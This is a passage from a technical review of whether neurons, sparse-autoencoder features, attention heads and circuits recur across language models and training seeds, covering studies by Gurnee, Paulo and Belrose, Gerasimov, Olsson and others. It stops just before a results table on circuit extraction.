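Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different seed. They ran 100 million tokens of text through all five. For each neuron in one copy, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the others.

Each copy has 98,304 neurons, so the best of that many correlations will be well above zero even if nothing really corresponds. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the neurons in each layer of the other copies with random mixtures of those neurons (roughly, a random rotation of the layer) and took the highest correlation with a mixture. The excess correlation of neuron i is the difference, averaged over the other copies m:

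ϱᵢ = average over m of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation with neuron j of copy m, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation with the jth random mixture. The mixtures are a demanding baseline because they carry much the same information as the neurons. Subtracting this baseline removes the similarity between the two layers as wholes and leaves only the similarity specific to individual neurons.

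Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) met it, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M has the same width and depth as GPT-2 small and a share close to GPT-2 medium's.

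Universal neurons matched consistently across the copies. A universal neuron's best correlation was on average only 0.105 higher in the copy where it matched best than in the copy where it matched worst. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths. But the copies differed only in their seeds, so models that differ more would probably share fewer neurons.

### What the recurring neurons do

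Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of the universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them. Most of the ones they could interpret fall into a few families:

| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it | A subtype of unigram neuron |
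| Previous token | A property of the preceding token, such as containing a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | First three layers |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and the like | Throughout |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical abstracts or places in Canada | Not reported |

Researchers found alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 English letters. Some families of recurring neurons are surprising because the model already receives each token's identity and position as input, so it would seem not to need neurons for them.

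The universal neurons are also unusual in being inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one thing. The inputs to other neurons roughly follow a bell curve, as the sum of many unrelated contributions would.

Gurnee and colleagues also studied how neurons affect the output, as well as what activates them. They compared each neuron's outgoing weights with the direction that the model uses to score each possible next token. Some neurons raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as years. Others lower the scores of a set, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, the neurons that raise scores become more common from about halfway through the network, and the ones that lower scores outnumber them in the last layers. Five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters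 show largely the same pattern. This kind of recurrence, in which the same roles appear at the same depths, can be seen without matching individual neurons across models.

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has very large outgoing weights but hardly changes the relative scores of the tokens, because it writes in a direction that contributes almost nothing to the scores. But the model divides the residual stream by its overall size before scoring. A large contribution in this direction increases that size, which shrinks every score and makes the prediction less certain. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron at higher values, the predictions became less certain, while the ranking of the correct token barely changed. They found an even clearer example in GPT-2 small. Few of the other universal neurons have had this kind of causal test.

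### Why neurons are a poor unit

If superposition is common, two networks could have all their features in common without a single universal neuron, so a low proportion of matching neurons is weak evidence of how many features they share. Suppose a neuron in network A responds to features f and g, and a neuron in network B responds to f and h. If the three features are independent and contribute equally, the neurons' correlation is 0.5. Subtracting any positive baseline leaves an excess below 0.5, so the pair fails the test even though both networks represent f. With four features per neuron and one in common, the correlation falls to 0.25.

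The 1–5% figure is best read as the share of neurons dedicated almost entirely to the same thing in several networks. It isn't a count of shared features, because universal neurons often have near-duplicates within the same network. For example, several neurons may respond to the same word.

### Dictionaries for different models

SAEs were supposed to solve this problem by giving each feature its own entry in a dictionary. They raise the separate questions of whether different language models have the same features and whether an SAE would find the same features twice in one model.

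Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic took up the question about different models in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), where they matched SAE features between two one-layer transformers by correlating their activations. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, extended this to larger models and asked whether the matched features are also arranged in the same way. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, they should be close together in the other. Their procedure was:

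1. Run the same text through both models and pair each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most. The models must split text into the same tokens for this to work.
2. Discard pairs that mainly respond to punctuation, spaces and the like, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and cases where several features share one partner.
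3. Compare the arrangement of the remaining decoder directions in the two models.

The comparison used two measures, SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA). SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the linear maps that make the two sets correlate best, and averages the resulting correlations. RSA lists the distances between every two features within each model, then correlates the two models' lists.

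Lan and colleagues compared the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, two of Google's open models. SVCCA gave a similarity score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they shuffled the feature pairs at random, and RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Features that activate on the same words are therefore arranged similarly in the two models, but only loosely, since SVCCA allows each space to be stretched and the stricter RSA gives a much lower score. Middle layers matched best, and the first layer of each model showed no significant similarity to any layer of the other.

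The comparison also found similarities between models in some groups of related features. In two Pythia models, 24 pairs of features for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Features for countries in Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that could be due to chance.

All these scores cover only the pairs that survived filtering, typically between 10% and 30% of the total and only 7% for two versions of Meta's Llama 3. The rest may not be shared, or the filter may have been too strict. Lan and colleagues conclude that the models learn "weakly universal" features, along with a notable fraction that are specific to one SAE.

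Each of these pairs also came from a single family of transformers. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares transformers with Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention heads. It uses SAEs to identify corresponding features in the two and reports closely analogous circuits for continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. If features recur across such different designs, they can't depend on attention.

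### Two dictionaries for the same model

A comparison between models is limited by the quality of the dictionaries it uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. They were TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest feature activations for each input and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising large activations.

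The SAEs shared 42% of their features under the strict rule, which checks both encoder and decoder directions. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Adding more SAEs only slowly increased the share of features with a match. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Some of these unshared features seemed to have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then tested how well the explanation predicted which passages would activate it. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to fragments of words. An SAE can evidently miss features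 that another SAE finds in the same activations.

Agreement depended heavily on the settings. It fell with larger dictionaries and larger k, and rose with longer training. Older-style SAEs, which use ReLU and a sparsity penalty, agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies with smaller ReLU SAEs had found that more than 90% of features in GPT-2 were shared between seeds.

Dictionaries can also agree too well. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. Matches between dictionaries in that collection may partly reflect their common starting weights. (Lan and colleagues used it for Gemma 2, but their two models have residual streams of different widths, so the common seed probably mattered less.)

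### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

A percentage for two SAEs doesn't say which features one can rely on. For that, Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each individual feature comes back. They took one of their 96 SAEs as a reference and compared each of its features with the other N = 95:

p̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ 1[maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7]

Here eᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i in the reference SAE, and eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the decoder direction of feature j in SAE k. The bracket equals 1 if SAE k contains at least one direction close enough to eᵢ, and 0 otherwise. So p̂ᵢ is the fraction of the other SAEs in which feature i reappears.

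The average was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if p̂ᵢ was at least 0.95 (at least 91 of the 95 SAEs) and unstable if it was at most 0.05 (at most four). About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. They describe these as two distinct regimes. The distribution does peak at each end, but the other 38% of features lie in between, and these must reappear about 60% of the time on average to give the overall average of 0.75.

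Explanations of the most unstable features are typically about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while those of the most stable features are typically about meaning or grammar, such as the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for the unstable group and 11.3% of those for the stable group. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could sort features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

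Removing stable features harms GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. It also causes a far larger drop in the share of the activations' variance that the SAE can reconstruct. Stable features are active more often, on 0.44% of tokens on average compared with 0.18% for unstable ones, but removing four times as many unstable features more than makes up for this difference.

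Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from a pool of features collected across many runs. After brief tuning, an SAE built from the features that reappeared most often reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. One built from the least reproducible features did worse than an SAE started from random weights. But tuning made some features in the first SAE less reproducible, so directions that don't recur must help somewhat with reconstruction.

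### A shared region with different axes

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features of different SAEs span the same region of the activation space, which each SAE divides up differently. Alternatively, these features might be noise, with each SAE filling its spare capacity in its own way. The region is smaller than the one the stable features span, which covers an effective 80% or so of GPT-2's dimensions, but still large enough for two runs to overlap a good deal by chance.

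Better evidence comes from a linear classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on one SAE to recognise unstable features from their directions alone. They then applied it to the features of another SAE, where it did almost as well, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of roughly 0.7. Unstable features must therefore lie in similar parts of the space from one run to the next, even though their individual directions don't match.

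The authors say that this does not prove that every unstable feature arises from a different choice of axes. The choice of SAE also makes a large difference. With dictionaries of equal size and about 60 features active at a time, the results for the same layer of GPT-2 were:

| Type of SAE | Stable | Unstable | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
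| TopK trained for several values of k at once | 71.6% | 2.8% | 87.6% |
| JumpReLU (each feature has a learned threshold) | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The network is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the SAE. The most reproducible type of SAE isn't necessarily the best, because it also leaves the most variance unexplained, and some of that variance may be the part that is hard to recover consistently.

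### Why another study matched fewer than 4%

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) reported far lower agreement in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, three months before Gerasimov and colleagues' study. They trained SAEs from different seeds on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and on copies of these models with some weights set to zero. Only 1.1–3.9% of features matched between seeds, including 2.7% for the intact Gemma 3 model and 2.3% for the intact Llama model.

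Both studies happen to include layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which makes it easier to see where the gap comes from:

| | Gerasimov and colleagues | Borobia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dictionary | 16,384 | 18,432 |
| Matching rule | Best match, cosine at least 0.7 | Each the other's best match, cosine at least 0.7 |
| Text used for training | 1 billion tokens | 1.5 million tokens |
| Result | 56% reappear in nearly every run | At most 3.9% match between two runs |

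Both studies used the same model, so the model can't explain why their results differ. Dictionary size can't explain it either, although Borobia and colleagues say that low agreement is expected from TopK dictionaries eight times as wide as the model. The dictionaries in the other study were nearly as large, and in GPT-2 they were 21 times as wide as the model.

The matching rule accounts for a little of the gap. Requiring two features to be each other's best match can only give a lower figure than matching in one direction, but Gerasimov and colleagues' results hardly changed when they switched to one-to-one matching. Their 56% figure is also stricter in another respect, because it counts only features that reappear in nearly every run.

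The remaining difference is in training. Borobia and colleagues used less than a six-hundredth as much text as the other study. They trained the Gemma SAEs for 20,000 steps with at least 2,048 activations per step, so they must have reused each token at least about 27 times. Their SAEs for the intact models left 36–41% of the variance unexplained, compared with about 11% for the main GPT-2 SAEs in the other study. The most likely explanation is that the SAEs hadn't trained on enough varied data to converge on a common set of features.

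Another of their results suggests the same thing. Far more features matched between an SAE for an intact model and one for a lightly pruned copy than between two SAEs for the same model. They used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons. If the SAEs for the intact and pruned models both started from seed 0, much of the match could come from starting weights that training had barely changed.

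Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the effect of data more directly. They trained SAEs on different amounts of activation data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose, in which encoder and decoder must both match. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched the reference was:

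| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

(BatchTopK limits the average number of active features per input to k across a batch, instead of limiting every input to k.) At 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK figure is close to what Borobia and colleagues found with 1.5 million. Yet even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has stabilized.

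The SAEs in this experiment probably started from the same weights, so it isn't quite a test of different seeds. In two of the three examples of matched features that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely if the starting weights had differed. SAEs with different starting weights might agree even less.

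More data may not bring complete agreement. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it should converge to the same features, provided that training finds the best solution and that only one exists, apart from the order of the features. If several dictionaries fit equally well, more data won't determine which one an SAE learns. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell as Gerasimov and colleagues trained on more text, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

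### Crowded features recur more often

Training dozens of SAEs to find which features are reliable takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict reliability from a single run. They trained three TopK SAEs from different seeds on Pythia-70M, and called a feature stable if both other SAEs had a match for it and unstable if neither did. With k = 64, the share of stable features reached 64% after a billion tokens.

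The best single predictor of whether a feature is stable was crowding, the feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding ranks the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is 61% for how often a feature is active and 87% for a combination of six such statistics.

Features in crowded regions recur more than isolated ones, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected that every SAE would have to find an isolated feature but could choose different features in a crowded region. One possible explanation is that every SAE uses many directions for the regions that matter most, and that isolated features often arise by chance from the starting weights.

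In a crowded region, a feature may be matched with a different one that happens to fall within the 0.7 threshold. Lim and colleagues checked this by correlating the activations of matched features. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match, and it was highest in the most crowded regions. They also rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps the crowding but destroys any real correspondence, and found that crowding no longer had any predictive power. The matches therefore seem to be genuine.

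This result is in tension with part of the shared-region explanation. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial example, the unreliable features were the 20 that shared a single plane, and 20 directions in one plane are bound to be crowded. If real SAEs behaved the same way, crowded features should be the unstable ones. The two findings can both still be true of GPT-2, because its unstable features spread over hundreds of dimensions and needn't be close together, but then the plane is a poor model of why they are unstable.

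Lim and colleagues also found that with k = 256, only 3.4% of features were stable after a billion tokens of training. In that setting, 69% of the dictionary never activated, but even among the features that did, only about 16% were stable. A low match rate can therefore come from a badly chosen k as well as from too little data.

This study, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues each used the same data order for all their seeds, so their figures measure only the effect of the starting weights. Lim and colleagues note that a shared order probably makes SAEs easier to match, so varying the order too might lower the rates.

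### Plausible features in untrained networks

Researchers often judge SAE features by whether someone can explain them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether such explanations depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights.

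A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE. It then used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activate the feature. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Among the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers. As a check, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even a repeated one, and scores fell almost to chance.

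A random network can do this well because the text already has the kind of structure that SAEs look for. Suppose the network's input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of properties of the text, almost all of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The list z stays the same and only the directions change, so an SAE can still recover z. Heap and colleagues show in small examples that this remains roughly true after the nonlinear steps, but they don't establish whether it is the main reason for their result.

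The trained and random networks did differ in the variety of tokens that activated each feature. In random networks, most features activated on one token or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers activated on a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract features. Explanation scores don't reflect this difference, because a feature that activates only on the word "lock" is easy to explain correctly.

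This undermines any argument that uses a good explanation of a feature as evidence that the model learned it. It also weakens some evidence for universality. If the dictionaries of two models both contain a feature for the word "lock", the models may have only their input text in common. A comparison between trained models should therefore include untrained ones, to show how much the models would share without training.

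Heap and colleagues' result does not show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and they say explicitly that they do not claim this. The result also does not undermine reappearance between seeds as a test, because the share of stable features fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues tried that test on a GPT-2 with random weights. Explanations and reappearance measure different things, and only reappearance has clearly distinguished the trained network from the random one.

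### When the difference lies in the network

Two dictionaries trained on the same network may disagree because of too little training or an unsuitable type of SAE. Researchers can test for both by changing the method and seeing whether agreement improves. If some disagreement remains however they train the SAEs, the network's activations may have no single best decomposition. For example, Lan and colleagues cite studies that found features for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The circle recurs across these models, but many pairs of axes describe it equally well, so two SAEs could learn different pairs without either being wrong.

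The agreement between SAEs trained on the same network sets a practical upper limit on the agreement between SAEs trained on different networks. Suppose two SAEs for network A share 75% of their features, and the same is true of network B. If an SAE for A and an SAE for B share 60% once the networks' coordinates are aligned, at most about 15 percentage points of the shortfall can be due to a difference between the networks. If SAEs for the same network share only 3%, we can't learn anything about the networks from a low score between them.

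A feature is most likely to reflect a real difference between models A and B if it appears in nearly every SAE for A and in none of many well-trained SAEs for B. Even then, B may still have the feature, since Paulo and Belrose's SAEs missed features that were present. A researcher would need to check B's activations directly, for instance by training a simple classifier on them to detect the property in new text.

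## Which attention heads and circuits recur in language models?

Each attention head is a separate part of the architecture, so researchers can compare heads across models without first training an SAE. They have found two simple kinds of head in almost every multi-layer transformer they have tested for them. Whole circuits are harder to compare because extracting a circuit twice from the same model often produces two different circuits.

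### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "lamp" followed "kettle" once and "kettle" appears again, the head makes "lamp" a more likely next word. It needs help from another head in an earlier layer. Here is what the two heads do with a string of four tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | kettle | lamp | river | kettle |
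| Note added by the previous-token head | none | "after kettle" | "after lamp" | "after river" |
| Does the note match the current token, "kettle"? | no | yes | no | no |

The previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. Position 2 then holds both its own token, "lamp", and the token before it, "kettle".

At position 4, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "kettle", and compares it with a key at each position. The keys come from the notes that the previous-token head wrote, so position 2 matches best. If the dot product is 5 there and 0 at the other three positions, the head puts e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%, of its attention on position 2. It then copies the token there, which raises the score of "lamp".

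An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, because each key would have to reflect both a token and the one before it. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it also works on nonsense. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) use this to define induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They show a model a repeated string of random tokens, and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's score.

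This definition doesn't specify how the head finds the right position. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another method in GPT-2, which they call pointer arithmetic. In the example, an earlier head at position 4 would look back to the first "kettle" and copy its position number, 1. The induction head would then attend to the next position, 2. The models they trained themselves can't use this method because they don't add position information to the residual stream. Two models can therefore both have induction heads but run different algorithms.

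### Where researchers have found induction heads

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied training snapshots of 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer. They appeared abruptly and early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Some small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change.

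In the same period the models became much better at in-context learning, which here means predicting later tokens better than earlier ones by using the text in between. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models of very different sizes, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. At 0.4, a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

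They proposed that induction heads are responsible for most of this ability. How good their evidence is depends on the type of model:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

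The causal evidence comes mainly from ablation. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They also changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from one position back:

new kⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here α is learned separately for each head, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. This change lets an induction head work without a previous-token head. With it, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and deeper models developed it sooner.

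Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots of some of them. Other heads that work together across layers may form at the same time and contribute to in-context learning. The mechanism may also change later in training while the in-context learning score stays at 0.4.

A structure can be universal without accounting for most of the behavior it contributes to. The test on random strings is direct evidence that large models contain induction heads. In a 40-layer model, some of the heads that passed this test also performed more abstract tasks. When one of them was given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next.

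Later studies also found an induction circuit in a different architecture, Mamba, although Mamba stores information about a token one position late. Trott notes that researchers still debate how directly induction heads are involved in in-context learning. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models copied rare tokens less accurately, although the copying rule is the same for every token. It also cites a 2025 study by Mahaut and Franzon in which models produced similar-looking repetition through quite different internal computations. Repetition in a model's output alone is therefore not enough to show that an induction head caused it.

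### Heads that attend one token back

If induction heads recur, the heads that feed them should too. Trott studied these previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads, to illustrate a more general point about what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. He lists five ways in which a mechanism might correspond across models:

- Function: it does the same job.
- Development: it appears at a similar point in training.
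- Position: it sits in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relation: it connects to other parts in the same way, as an induction head does to a previous-token head.
- Configuration: it occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards function as the minimum criterion for matching two mechanisms. The other criteria give more detail about how alike the mechanisms are and may help predict which models will share them.

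He ran sentences from ten English stories through his 36 Pythia networks, which have between 14 and 410 million parameters. For a sentence of n tokens, he scored head h by

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A_h(i, i − 1)

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the attention that token i pays to the token before it, and i runs from 2 to n. A head that always looks one token back scores 1.

The timing was very consistent across networks. A single curve fitted to all 36 networks, with only the training step as input, explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher scores. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same model and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

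These correlations are less impressive than they look. Most of Trott's checkpoints come from before the heads appeared, so each curve is nearly flat, rises once and then stays high. Any two such curves that rise at the same checkpoint will correlate almost perfectly, even if they level off at different heights. The rise came at about the same step in every network, which is more informative than the correlations.

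The heads were less consistent in where they formed. In the smallest model, the strongest ones tended to be in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others, and positions varied more between models of different sizes. The findings about position, unlike those about timing, did not hold when Trott used a different measure, a head's attention to the preceding token divided by its attention to the current one.

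Trott measured only where the heads attend. He did not switch them off or check whether they feed induction heads, so his results cover the heads' development and position but not their function or their relation to induction heads.

### Retraining 26 designs

Previous-token heads are an easy case of recurrence because their function is simple and useful to almost any language model. Bali and colleagues compared every head in a network with the heads in retrained copies of it to test how well heads recur in general.

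Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 networks in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of the configurations combined 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and used either Adam or AdamW as the optimiser. They trained each of these 50 times from different seeds, on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two configurations were versions of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, one with each optimiser. They trained each of these five times, on 9 billion tokens.

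They chose one network in each configuration as the anchor and gave each of its heads a stability score in four steps:

1. Run a prompt through the anchor and one other network. Compute the cosine between the head's attention matrix and that of a head in the same layer of the other network.
2. Average this cosine over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in that layer of the other network, and keep the highest average.
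4. Repeat for all the other networks, and average the results.

Written as one formula, the stability of head i in anchor network m is

Sᵢ = average over networks n of [ maxⱼ ( average over prompts p of cos(Aᵢᵐ(p), Aⱼⁿ(p)) ) ]

where Aᵢᵐ(p) is head i's attention matrix on prompt p. Like the best-match rules for neurons, this one ignores the order of the heads and lets several heads share a partner.

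In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again in the last layers. Other deep models had a similar dip, with the least stable layer between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers widened with model depth, mostly in the 8- and 12-layer models.

Some of the dip might come from heads that do the same job but are in different layers in different networks. Bali and colleagues checked this by allowing each head to be matched with any head in the other network, regardless of layer. Scores rose only slightly and followed the same pattern. Most heads' best matches were still at a similar depth, although the best matches for middle-layer heads were more often in neighbouring layers.

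They also switched off each head in the anchor network and measured how much worse its predictions became. Within each layer, they correlated this damage with the stability scores. The correlations tended to become more negative with depth, so in later layers the less stable heads mattered more. This is the weakest of their main findings, because they describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. With only eight heads in a layer, chance could plausibly explain any correlation weaker than about 0.7.

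### What a score of 0.70 means

The score has no null baseline, so it is hard to tell whether 0.70 is high or low. Bali and colleagues asked for prompts of 15 to 80 tokens. The evenly spread head and the one-token-back head compared earlier have a cosine similarity of 0.47 at 15 tokens and 0.25 at 80, both well below 0.70.

But other unrelated heads can look much more alike. Many heads send a large part of their attention to the first token whatever the text says, which researchers call an attention sink. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe one in Llama 3.2 3B that sends nearly eight times as much attention to the beginning-of-text token as to the body of the prompt. Suppose two heads each put a share s of their attention on the first token and the rest on one other token, but never the same one. At any position where they do this, the cosine between their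 attention weights is

s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

For s = 0.6 this is 0.69. Two heads could therefore score about 0.70 while agreeing on nothing except the first token.

Each head's score is an average across networks, so a score of 0.70 could mean a near-perfect match in half of them and a poor one in the rest, or a mediocre match in all of them. The figure for layer 5 also averages over eight heads, some of which recurred better than others. Even a high score would not show that two heads do the same thing, because heads with the same attention pattern can copy different information.

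A baseline like the one Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons would help. One could subtract the score a head gets against heads it isn't expected to match, such as randomly chosen heads in the same layer. Since heads in the middle layers are also the least like one another, this would probably make the dip shallower, but it might not remove the dip.

A baseline would also help to interpret the result for AdamW, which, unlike Adam, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, separately from the update that lowers the loss. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without MLPs, and hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Bali and colleagues tried it because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two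 layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. They suggest that limiting the growth of weights makes training runs end up with more similar heads.

Another possible explanation is that smaller query weights make attention flatter. If one of ten positions has a score of 4 and the rest have 0, it gets 86% of the attention, but halving the scores reduces this to 45%. Flat attention patterns resemble each other whatever the heads do, so AdamW may have raised the similarity of unrelated heads as well as matching ones. One could test this by checking whether the heads within a single network also become more alike under AdamW.

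Bali and colleagues compared the residual streams of retrained networks and found them consistently more stable than the heads that write to them. This could explain how networks with different heads produce similar outputs. However, they measured the streams with CKA, which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and a CKA of 0.9 can't be compared directly with a cosine of 0.7. CKA can also be fairly high for reasons unrelated to a shared mechanism. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* (2026) reports moderate CKA between different architectures even when all the models performed near chance.

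### Circuits for whole tasks

A task circuit typically combines several heads and MLP blocks. Much of the research uses indirect object identification, the task in Sun and Toneva's test, where John gives the drink to someone and the model should answer "Mary".

Circuits seem fairly consistent within a model family. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The circuits handled indirect objects and successor operations, such as going from Monday to Tuesday. The algorithms stayed the same even as individual components changed. According to Trott, the circuits also developed along similar paths in models of different sizes. These models share their training data and most of their design, so the findings show that circuits are robust to scale and further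 training, but not whether they are robust to a change of family.

Comparisons between families give mixed results. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers with 12 heads each, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports quite different circuits for comparing numbers, as when a model has to continue "The strike lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The circuit was concentrated in two attention heads in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160M it was spread over five heads and a component in the late MLP blocks, which also contributed to subject-verb agreement. This was the largest qualitative difference the study found between the two models, and it is consistent with the low Congruity score between the same two families on indirect objects.

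The evidence for recurrence is more favourable in logical reasoning. *A Implies B* (2024) describes a circuit in Mistral-7B for simple problems with stated rules and facts. Its four groups of heads find the relevant rule, move information about it, process the facts and choose the answer, respectively. Gemma 2 9B, from a different developer, has heads whose attention patterns fit the same four groups. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary. The groups were first identified in Mistral, and a researcher looking for known roles among hundreds of heads has a good chance of finding heads that fit each one.

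So models in the same family tend to share an algorithm, though not necessarily the components that carry it out. Models from different families sometimes have components with the same roles and sometimes divide the task among components differently. These comparisons cover only a handful of tasks and assume that each model has one circuit per task.

### One model, many circuits

To extract a circuit, researchers usually take a prompt and a corrupted version of it that calls for a different answer. They replace the signal that one component sends to another with the signal from the corrupted prompt. If this barely changes the output, they leave the connection out of the circuit. Testing every connection is slow, so many methods only estimate the effects. The resulting circuit depends on the prompts, the method and how small a change must be to be ignored.

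Li and Subramani tested how much it depends on the first two. They used five models from three families and six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect as that prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half the prompts. They did this once with heads and whole MLP blocks as the components and once with single neurons, using two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate the effects. The results with EAP-IG were:

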